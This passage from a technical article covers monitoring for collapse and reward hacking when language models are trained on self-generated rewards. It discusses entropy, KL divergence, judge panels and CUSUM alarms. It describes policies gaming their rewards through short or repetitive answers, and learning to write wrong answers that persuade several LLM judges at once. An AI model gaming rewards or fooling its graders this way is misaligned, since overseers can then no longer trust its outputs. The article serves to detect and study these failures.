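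Yet cut-off answers also became more common with their most successful method, which trained the model on a stronger model's answers. The student model picked up its teacher's wordy style, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5 to 65.3 per cent. Its accuracy on competition problems rose by 13 to 16 points. A length alarm would have gone off in both cases, and someone would have had to read a few answers to tell repetition from long-winded reasoning.

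Comparing how often each word appears with how often it appeared in the starting model's answers can reduce the need to choose a pattern in advance. Wu and colleagues describe a similar approach to published text, in which researchers tracked excess vocabulary in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of those from 2024.

Testing every word produces false alarms. With 20,000 words and a 5 per cent significance level, chance alone would make about 1,000 appear to have changed. Wu and colleagues advise looking for patterns in one sample and testing them in another, which would reduce those 1,000 to about 50. A stricter significance level would remove most of the rest. This search could have found the goblins without anyone thinking to look for them. It would be much less likely to find the overfamiliar tone that ChatGPT's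 users complained about, because a tone can change without any one word becoming much more common.

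## Entropy, self-agreement and distance from the starting model

Entropy, self-agreement and KL divergence from the starting model are computed directly from the policy's probabilities and answers, so nobody has to choose what to count, as they would with words or refusals. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends watching entropy and KL divergence, and claims that such measures give 30 to 100 steps' warning.

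### How to compute the three figures

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each point it has a probability π(v) for every token v in its vocabulary. *Token entropy*, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) defines it, measures how spread out these probabilities are:

token entropy = average over all positions of −Σ π(v)·log π(v).

It is zero if the model is always certain of the next token. *Answer entropy* applies the same formula to final answers. If a share p(a) of the samples for one question give the answer a, then

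answer entropy = −Σ p(a)·log p(a).

A model can word its reasoning in many different ways and still reach the same answer every time, so the entropy of its wording can be high while the entropy of its answers is low.

*Self-agreement* is the share of samples that match the majority answer to their question. With M questions and N samples for each,

self-agreement = (number of samples that match their question's majority answer) / (M·N).

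In a plain majority-vote loop this is also the average reward, so training directly pushes it up.

The KL divergence compares the policy π with a saved copy of the starting model:

KL = average of log[π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)],

where the average runs over prompts x and the policy's own answers y. For a single answer the logarithm can be negative, which makes small samples noisy. Shafayat and colleagues instead averaged r − 1 − log r, where r = π_start/π. This has the same average but is never negative. They reported KL per token. The figure for a whole answer is much larger, so a threshold from one run is useless in another that measures KL differently.

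The table applies the formulas to the earlier example, in which the model answers 47 + 38 eight times. It treats the shares as exact probabilities, uses natural logarithms and computes the KL divergence from the final answers alone.

| Answers | Self-agreement | Answer entropy | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 75 five times, 85 three times | 0.625 | 0.66 | 0 |
| The error spreads: 75 seven times, 85 once | 0.875 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
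| The model learns to carry: 75 once, 85 seven times | 0.875 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Answer entropy, like self-agreement, is the same for both outcomes. KL divergence is larger for the improvement, because the model's most likely answer had to change. A KL alarm set at 0.3 would stop the improving run and let the other continue.

### A run that ended in a single answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, mostly from competition mathematics. They based the rewards on the model's own majority votes and added a small penalty on KL divergence. They then tested the model on three other sets of competition problems.

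Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at roughly double its starting level and about three quarters of what the same model achieved with an answer key. By step 1,200 the model was answering every question with incoherent text followed by the number 1. Self-agreement and KL divergence jumped only as accuracy collapsed, so the run gives no evidence that either can predict a collapse.

Although the final answers were all the same, token entropy was very high because the text before them was almost random. An alarm triggered only by low token entropy would have missed this collapse. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes runaway entropy growth as a danger in ordinary reinforcement learning too, so an entropy alarm needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

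Self-agreement doesn't always jump upwards either. In *M-GRPO*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on a different set of mathematics problems, and self-agreement rose at first, then crashed along with accuracy. In their main comparison, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 61.5 per cent of the MATH500 test problems before training, 79.2 per cent at its best checkpoint and 47.5 per cent at the end. A monitor should therefore respond to a sudden change in either direction.

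### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

In the most systematic comparison, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the DAPO problems with five rewards, all computed from the model's own output. With every reward, accuracy rose and later fell, but the failures looked different from one reward to another.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
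| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average token entropy | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetition |

The answers are short because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003, so the model can raise its reward by writing less. With the two entropy rewards, it can raise its reward by repeating itself, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict and lowers the average entropy.

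Entropy fell in both cases, so an entropy alarm alone could not have distinguished them. Average answer length could have, because one model's answers shrank while the others filled up with repeated text.

He and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per question. Some settings delayed the collapse, but almost none prevented it. When they combined the settings that had made majority voting most stable, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data. Adding a KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic.

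The number of answers per question had a larger effect, though its direction is unclear. In He and colleagues' runs, majority voting collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. Bai and colleagues, however, found that more answers slowed the collapse. The two teams used different models and training problems, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A number of steps that is safe in one set-up may not be safe in another.

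### Falling entropy in healthy runs

He and colleagues compared training on majority votes with training on an answer key. Early in training, entropy fell faster under majority voting, while the self-trained model was matching or beating the one trained on the answer key. An entropy alarm at that point would have stopped a run that was still improving.

Entropy often falls in ordinary reinforcement learning as well. *No Free Lunch* reports that performance rises as entropy H declines, and cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such runs:

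performance = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are positive constants for a given run. According to this formula, the model pays for every improvement with some of its remaining entropy, and performance cannot exceed b − a, the value at which entropy reaches zero.

The formula is only a summary of past runs, and other experiments don't fit it well. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the correlation between the two varied greatly between tasks. It also found that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely when the loss of entropy was more severe. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes runs in which a stronger entropy bonus improved test results, and concludes that premature entropy collapse generally leads to worse performance.

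A steep early fall in entropy is thus a reasonable cause for concern, but a low level by itself is not. High initial entropy isn't reassuring either, since He et al. found that two base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned relatives but collapsed sooner.

### The Model Collapse Step needs correct answers

He and colleagues used the timing of collapse as a test for choosing which model to train. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the number of steps a model can train on its own majority votes before its reward accuracy falls below 1 per cent. Reward accuracy is the share of samples for which the vote gives the same reward as an answer key would.

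Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven with the answer key.

Detecting the Model Collapse Step requires ground-truth labels, although the paper describes the test as needing none. The training uses no labels, but the formula for reward accuracy compares every sample with the correct answer. A team without an answer key could not tell when reward accuracy had crossed the 1 per cent line, so it could not use the step as an alarm.

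It would also be a very late alarm, because more than 99 per cent of the rewards are wrong by the time reward accuracy is below 1 per cent. The measure suits its original purpose of comparing models in short trial runs that are meant to be discarded.

### Why small sets of problems did not collapse

He and colleagues trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The researchers repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. The runs on 32 problems never collapsed, and the runs on 512 always did.

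Self-agreement could not have distinguished these outcomes. On 32 problems it approached 100 per cent while true accuracy stayed high. He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. Self-agreement again rose towards its maximum, and after 100 training steps every majority answer was still wrong. Surprisingly, the model's scores on two other sets of competition problems improved, so entrenching these errors had not damaged its general ability.

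KL divergence did better, but the margin was small. After 600 steps it was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A threshold between those values would have worked, but the team would have needed to know both beforehand.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes an explanation for why the number of problems matters. Some changes to a model's weights affect the answer to one problem, while others shift the answers to all problems the same way, for example toward a particular number or toward short answers. With N problems, each one gets only 1/N of the training signal, so the model takes longer to settle on its separate answers. Every problem contributes to the shared preference, which grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. With more problems, the shared preference therefore has more time to take over before the separate answers settle.

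In Ding's simplified model, where every question has two possible answers and the policy samples three at a time, collapse sets in above a critical number of problems:

N_critical ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²·G).

Here δ is the size of the random disturbance that starts the shared preference, λ measures how strongly that preference affects each problem, and G is larger when the model is less sure of its answers at the start. In simulations, collapse began when λ²·N·G reached about 2.6. If the model initially gives its preferred answer 62 per cent of the time, G is about 0.51, and the critical number is about 500 problems for λ = 0.1 and about 130 for λ = 0.2. These values of λ are invented, so the closeness of the critical numbers to He and colleagues' boundary is a coincidence.

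If the model starts out giving its preferred answers more than 79 per cent of the time, the shared preference fades instead of growing. This may help explain another of Shafayat and colleagues' results. When they trained on the easiest third of the DAPO problems, self-agreement quickly settled at around 0.9 and accuracy held up through three passes over the data. Choosing the problems with the highest initial self-agreement, which needs no labels, worked about as well as choosing them with an answer key. Self-agreement may therefore be more useful for selecting problems before training than as an alarm during it.

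Ding also tested the explanation on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse. Forecasts made before training ranked the runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse, so a team can't yet use the formula to determine how many problems are safe.

The theory suggests that computing answer entropy over all questions together would be a better check for the failure that Shafayat and colleagues saw, because it separates growing confidence from a collapse into one answer. If a model gives 16 questions 16 different answers, and repeats the same answer each time it sees a given question, its entropy is zero on every question but its pooled entropy is ln 16, or 2.77. If it answers 1 to every question, its pooled entropy is also zero.

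Ding used a similar quantity as a training bonus, rewarding the model for varying its answers across a batch. The bonus suppressed collapse into a single answer, but the small transformer developed a different shared pattern instead, and accuracy still suffered. A normal pooled entropy therefore rules out only collapse into a single answer.

### A run in which agreement and accuracy rose together

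Rising self-agreement can be a sign of real learning. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 2,000 easy mathematics problems that had correct answers and 18,000 harder ones that they treated as unlabelled. After training on the easy problems, the model answered each hard problem twice. If the answers matched, the loop accepted that answer as a pseudo-label. If they differed, the model could reconsider them, and the loop left the most uncertain problems for a later round.

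Over three rounds, the share of hard problems with matching answers rose, and so did the accuracy of the pseudo-labels. A 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 38.5 per cent before training to 45.3, 46.6 and 50.6 per cent after rounds one, two and three. An alarm triggered by every rise in agreement would have stopped this run while the model was improving.

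This loop had an advantage over plain majority voting because the 2,000 problems with correct answers stayed in the training data every round. Training on them kept rewarding methods that worked, and many of those methods probably carried over to the harder problems. The experiment shows that agreement and accuracy can rise together when a loop includes such problems, but three rounds are too few to show that this would continue.

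Matching pairs are also a coarse measure. A model that gives the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time will match itself in about 94 per cent of pairs. Yu and colleagues could tell that the agreement in their run was mostly a good sign because they had the correct answers to the hard problems.

### Confident errors leave little trace

A gross collapse is easy to see because it changes almost everything the model writes. Becoming confident in a wrong answer takes a much smaller change, and He and colleagues' theorem makes it possible to calculate how small. In the limit, a majority-vote loop produces the starting model with every answer except the majority answer removed. If that answer had a share p at the start, each remaining response is 1/p times as probable as before, so

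KL from the start = log(1/p) = −log p.

For p = 0.40, the KL divergence is 0.92 for the whole response, or less than 0.002 per token if the response is 500 tokens long. The result is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. If the right answer began with a share of 35 per cent and training somehow made it certain instead, the KL divergence would be 1.05, so the model would again end up further from its starting point than if it had settled on the wrong answer.

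Real training also changes features unrelated to the answer, such as style and length, so the measured KL divergence will usually be higher. This makes a shift this small even harder for a monitor to detect, because ordinary changes in wording can easily mask it.

Waiting for self-agreement to become extreme does not help either. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice questions with majority-vote rewards. They counted a question as locked in when one option reached a probability of 95 per cent. In the question sets they trained on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and no other option later overtook the locked-in one.

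The outcome was usually settled much earlier, in a short race between the two leading options. Chance plays a large part because each update depends on a handful of sampled answers. In one simulated example, the option that started in second place won 30 per cent of the time. Hwang and colleagues could forecast the winners reasonably well before training, using the model's initial probabilities and a measurement of how an update to one option affects the others. Their forecast needs no labels, but it predicts only which option will win, not whether that option is correct. Their experiments also used single-token answers, which are much simpler than pages of reasoning.

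Combining several measurements might catch what each one misses. Abahana (2026) tried this in *When RLHF Fails* with small models, about the size of GPT-2, that learned from a reward model. The study counted a case of reward hacking whenever the reward model's score for a prompt rose between two checkpoints while an outside judge's score fell. It then tried to predict these cases with a statistical model, using measurements from the earlier checkpoint that included KL divergence, repetition, variety of wording and answer length.

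The predictor caught 79 per cent of the cases, but five out of six of its warnings were false alarms. It may do worse on a new run, because the data used to fit it and the data used to test it shared prompts and training runs. Its inputs also included the scores of two outside judges and the disagreement between them, so its success can't be attributed to the policy's own figures alone.

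## Agreement and disagreement among several judges

One input to Abahana's predictor was how far two outside judges disagreed. Disagreement alone can also prove that judges have made mistakes, without labels or any assumption about what kind of errors they make.

### What disagreement proves

Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on the same 100 answers and differ on 30 of them. Each answer is either right or wrong, so exactly one judge is mistaken about each of those 30. The judges have therefore made at least 30 errors between them. Two judges who were both 90 per cent accurate would have made at most 20, so they cannot both be that accurate. If two judges differ on a share d of the answers, then

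average accuracy of the two judges ≤ 1 − d/2.

Here the limit is 85 per cent. Their real accuracy is lower if they also agree on some wrong verdicts.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this logic to build an alarm that works for any fixed list of verdicts. The team chooses a minimum accuracy that every judge should reach on every kind of answer. The alarm sounds if no possible answer key would let all the judges reach that minimum.

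For two judges, let n(u, v, t) be the number of answers to which the first judge gives verdict u and the second gives v, when the right verdict is t. These numbers are unknown, but they must satisfy three conditions:

- They are whole numbers, and none is negative.
- For each pair of verdicts, the sum of n(u, v, t) over all t equals the number of times the team observed that pair.
- For each t, both judges give the verdict t in at least a share x of the cases where t is right.

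All three conditions are linear in the unknown counts, so a standard linear programme over whole numbers can check whether any solution exists.

The calculation can use each judge's totals alone, but recording the verdict on each answer is better. Two judges who each say yes to 60 of 100 answers have the same totals, even if they disagree on 30 answers.

Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders judge which of two chatbot answers, A or B, is better, or call a tie. The two graders were GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators, who decided by vote. In a longer paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off at any required accuracy above 46 per cent. The published counts do not support that figure, because the table shows an answer key that fits all 25 pairs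 of verdicts and under which both graders are right at least two thirds of the time on every label.

| Right verdict | Comparisons | Creators correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B is better | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The alarm should therefore sound only when disagreement exceeds two thirds. Judged against the votes of other human experts, GPT-4 recognised 14 per cent of the ties, so it performed far worse than the disagreement could prove.

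### What "no false positives" means

Corrada-Emmanuel says the alarm has no false positives. When it fires, at least one judge has missed the required accuracy on that batch, provided the calculation is right and every answer has a correct verdict. For matters of taste, there may be no correct verdict. The alarm does not identify the judge or show that training caused the errors.

The guarantee also covers only the answers in the batch. Two judges that make independent errors and are each exactly 90 per cent accurate in the long run will differ on more than 20 answers in about a quarter of 100-answer batches. The alarm would be correct about each of those batches, but a team that stopped training every time it went off would often stop a healthy run.

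When the judges agree on everything, the test can't rule out any level of accuracy. Two judges that give the same 100 verdicts could both be right every time or wrong every time, depending on the unknown answer key. A loop that trains the policy towards answers all the judges accept can therefore keep this alarm from going off while quality falls.

### Wrong answers that persuade other judges

Zhou tested whether other judges would also accept the wrong answers that the self-grading Qwen model had accepted. These judges came from other model families, had no part in the training, and graded the same answers from before and after it. The table gives the results for the most conservative run, and its last column shows how much more often each judge accepted right answers than wrong ones.

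| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Lead of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 points |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 points |
| Qwen3, 14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 points |
| Panel of the first three, all must accept | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 points |

The share of wrong answers that the unanimous panel accepted rose from 44 per cent to 65 per cent, averaged over three runs. In the run shown, the panel was barely stricter than its Llama member alone. The three judges unanimously approved 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent.

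When Zhou rewarded the policy for answers that all three judges accepted, the panel went from accepting 41 per cent of wrong answers to accepting 73 per cent, while true accuracy did not change. The policy had learned to write errors that were convincing in general, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which had no part in the reward, also went from accepting 56 per cent of wrong answers to accepting 85 per cent.

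Zhou's figures also show that the logical test can prove little when judges share their errors. After the original training, the small Qwen judge rejected 9 per cent of wrong answers and the Gemma judge rejected 8 per cent. Even if they never rejected the same answer, they would have differed on only about 15 per cent of all answers. The test could not have ruled out that both were 92 per cent accurate, but each gave the right verdict only about 27 per cent of the time.

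The stricter Llama judge would have been more useful. It must have disagreed with the small Qwen judge on at least a third of the answers, so the two could not both have been more than 83 per cent accurate. However, they already disagreed on at least 18 per cent before training, so high disagreement would have revealed poor judges without showing when the drift began.

### Why counting approvals does not help

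Zhou explains the panel's failure by assuming that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose each of three judges has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a plausible wrong answer and a 20 per cent chance of accepting an implausible one. If half of the wrong answers are plausible, each judge accepts 50 per cent of them. If the judges' errors were unrelated, all three would accept 12.5 per cent of the wrong answers. Instead, all three accept 26 per cent, because they tend to be fooled by the same answers.

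Now suppose training makes every wrong answer plausible. Unanimous approval rises to 51 per cent and majority approval to 90 per cent. Requiring more approvals lowers both the starting rate and the final rate, but the rate still rises. If greater plausibility makes every judge more likely to approve, it also makes any required number of approvals more likely. Zhou proves this for every rule under which an extra approval never turns acceptance into rejection.

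The proof does not apply to a judge that uses different evidence. Zhou had the small Qwen judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accept that answer only if it matched the judge's own. The judge accepted about 1 per cent of wrong answers both before and after training, and 97 per cent of right ones. A wrong answer could pass only if the judge happened to make the same mistake. Letting the judge see the policy's answer worked just as well if it first committed to its own answer. When the judge was told to recompute the solution before grading but did not have to commit to an answer, it still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers.

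A disagreement between two separately produced solutions is therefore more useful than a disagreement between two opinions of the same solution. But the judge must be able to solve the problem, as this one usually could. On programming tasks, committing to a solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge and slightly hurt a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The method also needs final answers that can be compared, which essays don't have.

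### How many independent judges a panel contains

The usual way to measure shared error is the correlation ρ between judges' mistakes, averaged over all pairs of judges. It needs labels, at least on a sample. For k judges,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 examples, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

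The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their votes more correlated. The panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes even on the examples where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, so the ambiguity of some examples doesn't fully account for the correlation.

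Kohli's panel included models such as GPT-4o that are now well behind the best. Newer models may be more accurate without being more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares several panels on pairs of answers where the preferred answer is known. The table gives the results for 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
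|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six leading and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Mixing strong and weak models provided more independent evidence, but the majority vote of the three strong models was still the most accurate. The number of effective votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap, so a team can't use it to identify the most accurate panel.

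The benefit of a panel also varies by task. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges and estimated that they were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. The panel did better than any of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among leading models on RewardBench, where the correlation was 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies.

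A low correlation between judges' votes can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues simulated a failure in part of a panel by reversing the reference labels of some answer pairs. They chose pairs in which judges with a strong bias towards one position already favoured the answer that the reversed label marked as worse. With 20 per cent of the labels reversed, the measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared to contain six effective judges instead of 3.4, even though its majority decisions had become less reliable.

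Correcting for correlation has had mixed results so far. In their survey *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that one study found a clear benefit, Kohli found little, and neither tested the correction during reinforcement learning.

### When agreement does indicate correctness

Agreement among judges is still some evidence that a verdict is correct. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 examples, and 9 per cent of those verdicts were wrong. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 37 per cent of the time, about four times as often. But nine independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on only about 0.02 per cent of such examples, so a team that assumed independence would have been far too confident.

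Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested agreement on a larger scale, mostly between repeated answers from one model. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers to each question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, collecting 265,000 answers to GPQA science questions and AIME competition problems. Ding then measured how well a model's agreement with itself predicted whether its most common answer was correct.

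The rank correlation was positive in all 12 comparisons but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was highest for the mid-sized model on AIME and lowest for the largest model on GPQA. AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, while GPQA offers four options, so chance agreement is much less likely on AIME. The largest model reached at least 80 per cent agreement on 77 per cent of its GPQA results, but 48 per cent of those majorities were wrong, compared with 28 per cent for the mid-sized model with step-by-step reasoning.

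Agreement was more useful for deciding how many answers to draw. Stopping as soon as a consensus appeared cut the number of answers drawn by 60 per cent without increasing the error rate. Deciding when to stop is much easier than deciding which answers to trust, because it only requires predicting what the majority answer among 50 would have been.

Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option. Chance would have produced about five such matches, given how often each model chose each letter. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, but the result for Claude Opus 4.7 could have been chance. The samples are small, and some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Still, the results show why agreement between models from different companies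 is not independent confirmation.

Disagreement among judges is more informative than agreement. When judges split on a question with a right answer, at least one of them is wrong, whatever they have in common. Gupta and Joshi also cite work on a model called CompassVerifier, in which most of the answers that divided the checkers were incorrect. Unanimity only makes an error less likely, and measuring by how much requires labels. By the end of Zhou's run, it made almost no difference, since about 80 per cent of all the policy's answers were wrong, as were 77 per cent of those that all three judges had approved.

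## Setting thresholds and measuring the warning time

To use a verdict rate or a refusal count as an alarm, a team has to decide what value is normal, how far the figure may move, and what happens if it moves further. The team should decide this before training starts. Anyone who picks a threshold after seeing the curve can find one that would have caught the failure, and during a promising run the team may be tempted to loosen a threshold that the figure has just crossed.

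### How far a figure moves by chance

Suppose a team fixes a set of 1,000 prompts, draws one answer to each before training, and finds that the judge accepts 72 per cent. A second draw from the same policy would give a slightly different rate, because the model samples its answers at random. The standard error measures the typical size of these differences:

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

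This standard error is an upper limit if the prompts stay the same, because the formula uses the same 72 per cent chance of an accepted answer for every prompt. Suppose the judge always accepts the answers to 600 of the prompts, never accepts those to 160, and accepts half of those to the other 240. The average is still 72 per cent, but only the 240 uncertain prompts vary between draws, and the standard error falls to 0.8 points. A team that picked new prompts for every check would lose this advantage. The sampling settings and the length limit also have to stay fixed, because changing them can move the figure by itself.

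A common choice is to sound the alarm when the figure is more than three standard errors from its baseline, here about 4.3 points in either direction. An unchanged policy has a 0.27 per cent chance of setting it off on any one check. Over 500 checks, that gives an average of 500 × 0.0027, or about 1.35, false alarms, and a 74 per cent chance of at least one. A team that tracks six figures this way can expect about eight false alarms per run. If the six figures come from the same answers, the false alarms will tend to occur together, but their average number stays the same.

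This calculation assumes that the team knows the true starting rate. If the team measured the baseline only once, the baseline has as much random error as any later check, and the average number of false alarms on a single figure rises from 1.35 to about 17. Most of these would come from runs whose baseline was far off by chance. Averaging ten baseline measurements lowers the average to about two false alarms, so a few extra checks before training are well worth doing.

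Wider limits also reduce false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm across six figures and 500 checks below 5 per cent, the team would need to set the limits about 6.1 points from the baseline. The team would then usually miss a real rise of four points. The team could also wait for several crossings in a row. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) suggests intervening when token entropy has been below 0.10 for about ten consecutive steps. This filters out brief dips but delays the response by about ten steps.

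### Adding up small shifts

A slowly growing skew may raise the verdict rate by only a point or two for a long time. No single check looks unusual, although forty checks in a row slightly above the baseline would be very unlikely by chance. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that Page published in 1954, adds up these small differences. If z is the distance of the latest figure from its baseline, in standard errors, then

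new sum = max(0, old sum + z − k),

and the alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold h. The sum starts at zero. The allowance k pulls it back towards zero while the figure only fluctuates around its baseline. This version detects rises, and a second sum that uses −z detects falls. *SafeDream* (2026) applies the same formula to conversations in which a user gradually leads a model into unsafe territory, where each message looks only mildly suspicious.

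The table shows an invented run with a baseline of 72 per cent, a standard error of 1.4 points, k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Check | Verdict rate | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.4% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 74.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 74.8% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 74.1% | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 73.4% | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 75.5% | 2.5 | 6.5 (alarm) |

None of these values is three standard errors from the baseline, so the simple alarm would not have gone off.

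The next table compares the average number of checks before an alarm under the two rules when both detect only rises. The CUSUM figures use a standard approximation.

| Lasting rise in the verdict rate | Three-standard-error alarm | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 740 | 940 |
| 0.7 points | 161 | 38 |
| 1.4 points | 44 | 10 |
| 4.3 points | 2 | 2.5 |

The CUSUM detects small lasting rises about four times as fast as the simple alarm, with fewer false alarms. The simple alarm is slightly faster for large jumps, so a team could reasonably run both, though this would add some false alarms.

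At each check, the classical CUSUM adds the logarithm of how much more likely the observation is after the change than before it. Setting the threshold h to the natural logarithm of γ then guarantees an average of at least γ checks before a false alarm. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this guarantee to decide when a model can stop reasoning. With normally distributed noise and a rise of one standard error, the amount added is exactly z − 0.5, as in the example. For h = 5, the guaranteed average is 148 checks, far below the estimated 940, so the guarantee is very conservative. A guaranteed average of 500 checks would require h = 6.2.

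The delay in detecting a real change is inversely proportional to the KL divergence of the figure's new distribution from its old one. With normal noise, this divergence is half the square of the shift measured in standard errors, so a shift half as large takes about four times as many checks to detect. Using four times as many prompts per check would halve the standard error and bring the number of checks back down. Frequent small checks and occasional large ones therefore need about the same total number of answers to detect a given shift.

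These results assume that the observations are independent and that their distribution changes abruptly, once. Training violates both assumptions, because neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights and a healthy policy changes throughout the run. As the policy learns, its verdict rate should rise, so a CUSUM measured against the starting value will eventually raise a false alarm. The standard error from the formula is therefore a minimum, and the team needs earlier healthy runs to see how much the monitored figure normally moves.

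*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studies how quickly a detector can find the point within an answer where a model begins to make things up. Even in this narrower task, detectors were much slower than the theoretical minimum. That minimum was a delay of about 1.3 tokens with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but at a matched false-alarm rate a trained CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens and a simpler detector took 31. The CUSUM's figure covers only the cases it caught. A detector that misses the difficult cases can therefore have a short average delay, so a delay means little without the share of missed cases and the false-alarm rate.

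### Baselines that follow the run

Comparing each figure with its recent average allows for the movement seen in healthy runs, but it can hide slow drift. Suppose the verdict rate climbs by 0.02 points per step and goes from 72 to 94 per cent in 1,100 steps, about the same total rise as in Zhou's experiment. If the team checks every step and compares each rate with the average of the previous ten, the expected gap is always 0.11 points. That is less than a tenth of a standard error, and neither alarm could reliably distinguish it from chance. The gap from the starting value, by contrast, reaches 4.3 points after a little over 200 steps, when the verdict rate is still about 76 per cent.

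The recent average still helps detect sudden jumps, but it can't replace a fixed baseline. The same problem affects KL divergence if developers update the reference model during training, as self-rewarding loops do in every round. Verma says refreshing the reference about every 100 steps may help when a policy has drifted too far, but prefers to keep it fixed in most cases.

The best baseline is the figure's average and spread at each step across earlier healthy runs of the same set-up. An alarm then means the figure is rising faster than it did when training worked. A team with no such runs has to use the figure's starting value and accept that real progress will sometimes trigger an inspection.

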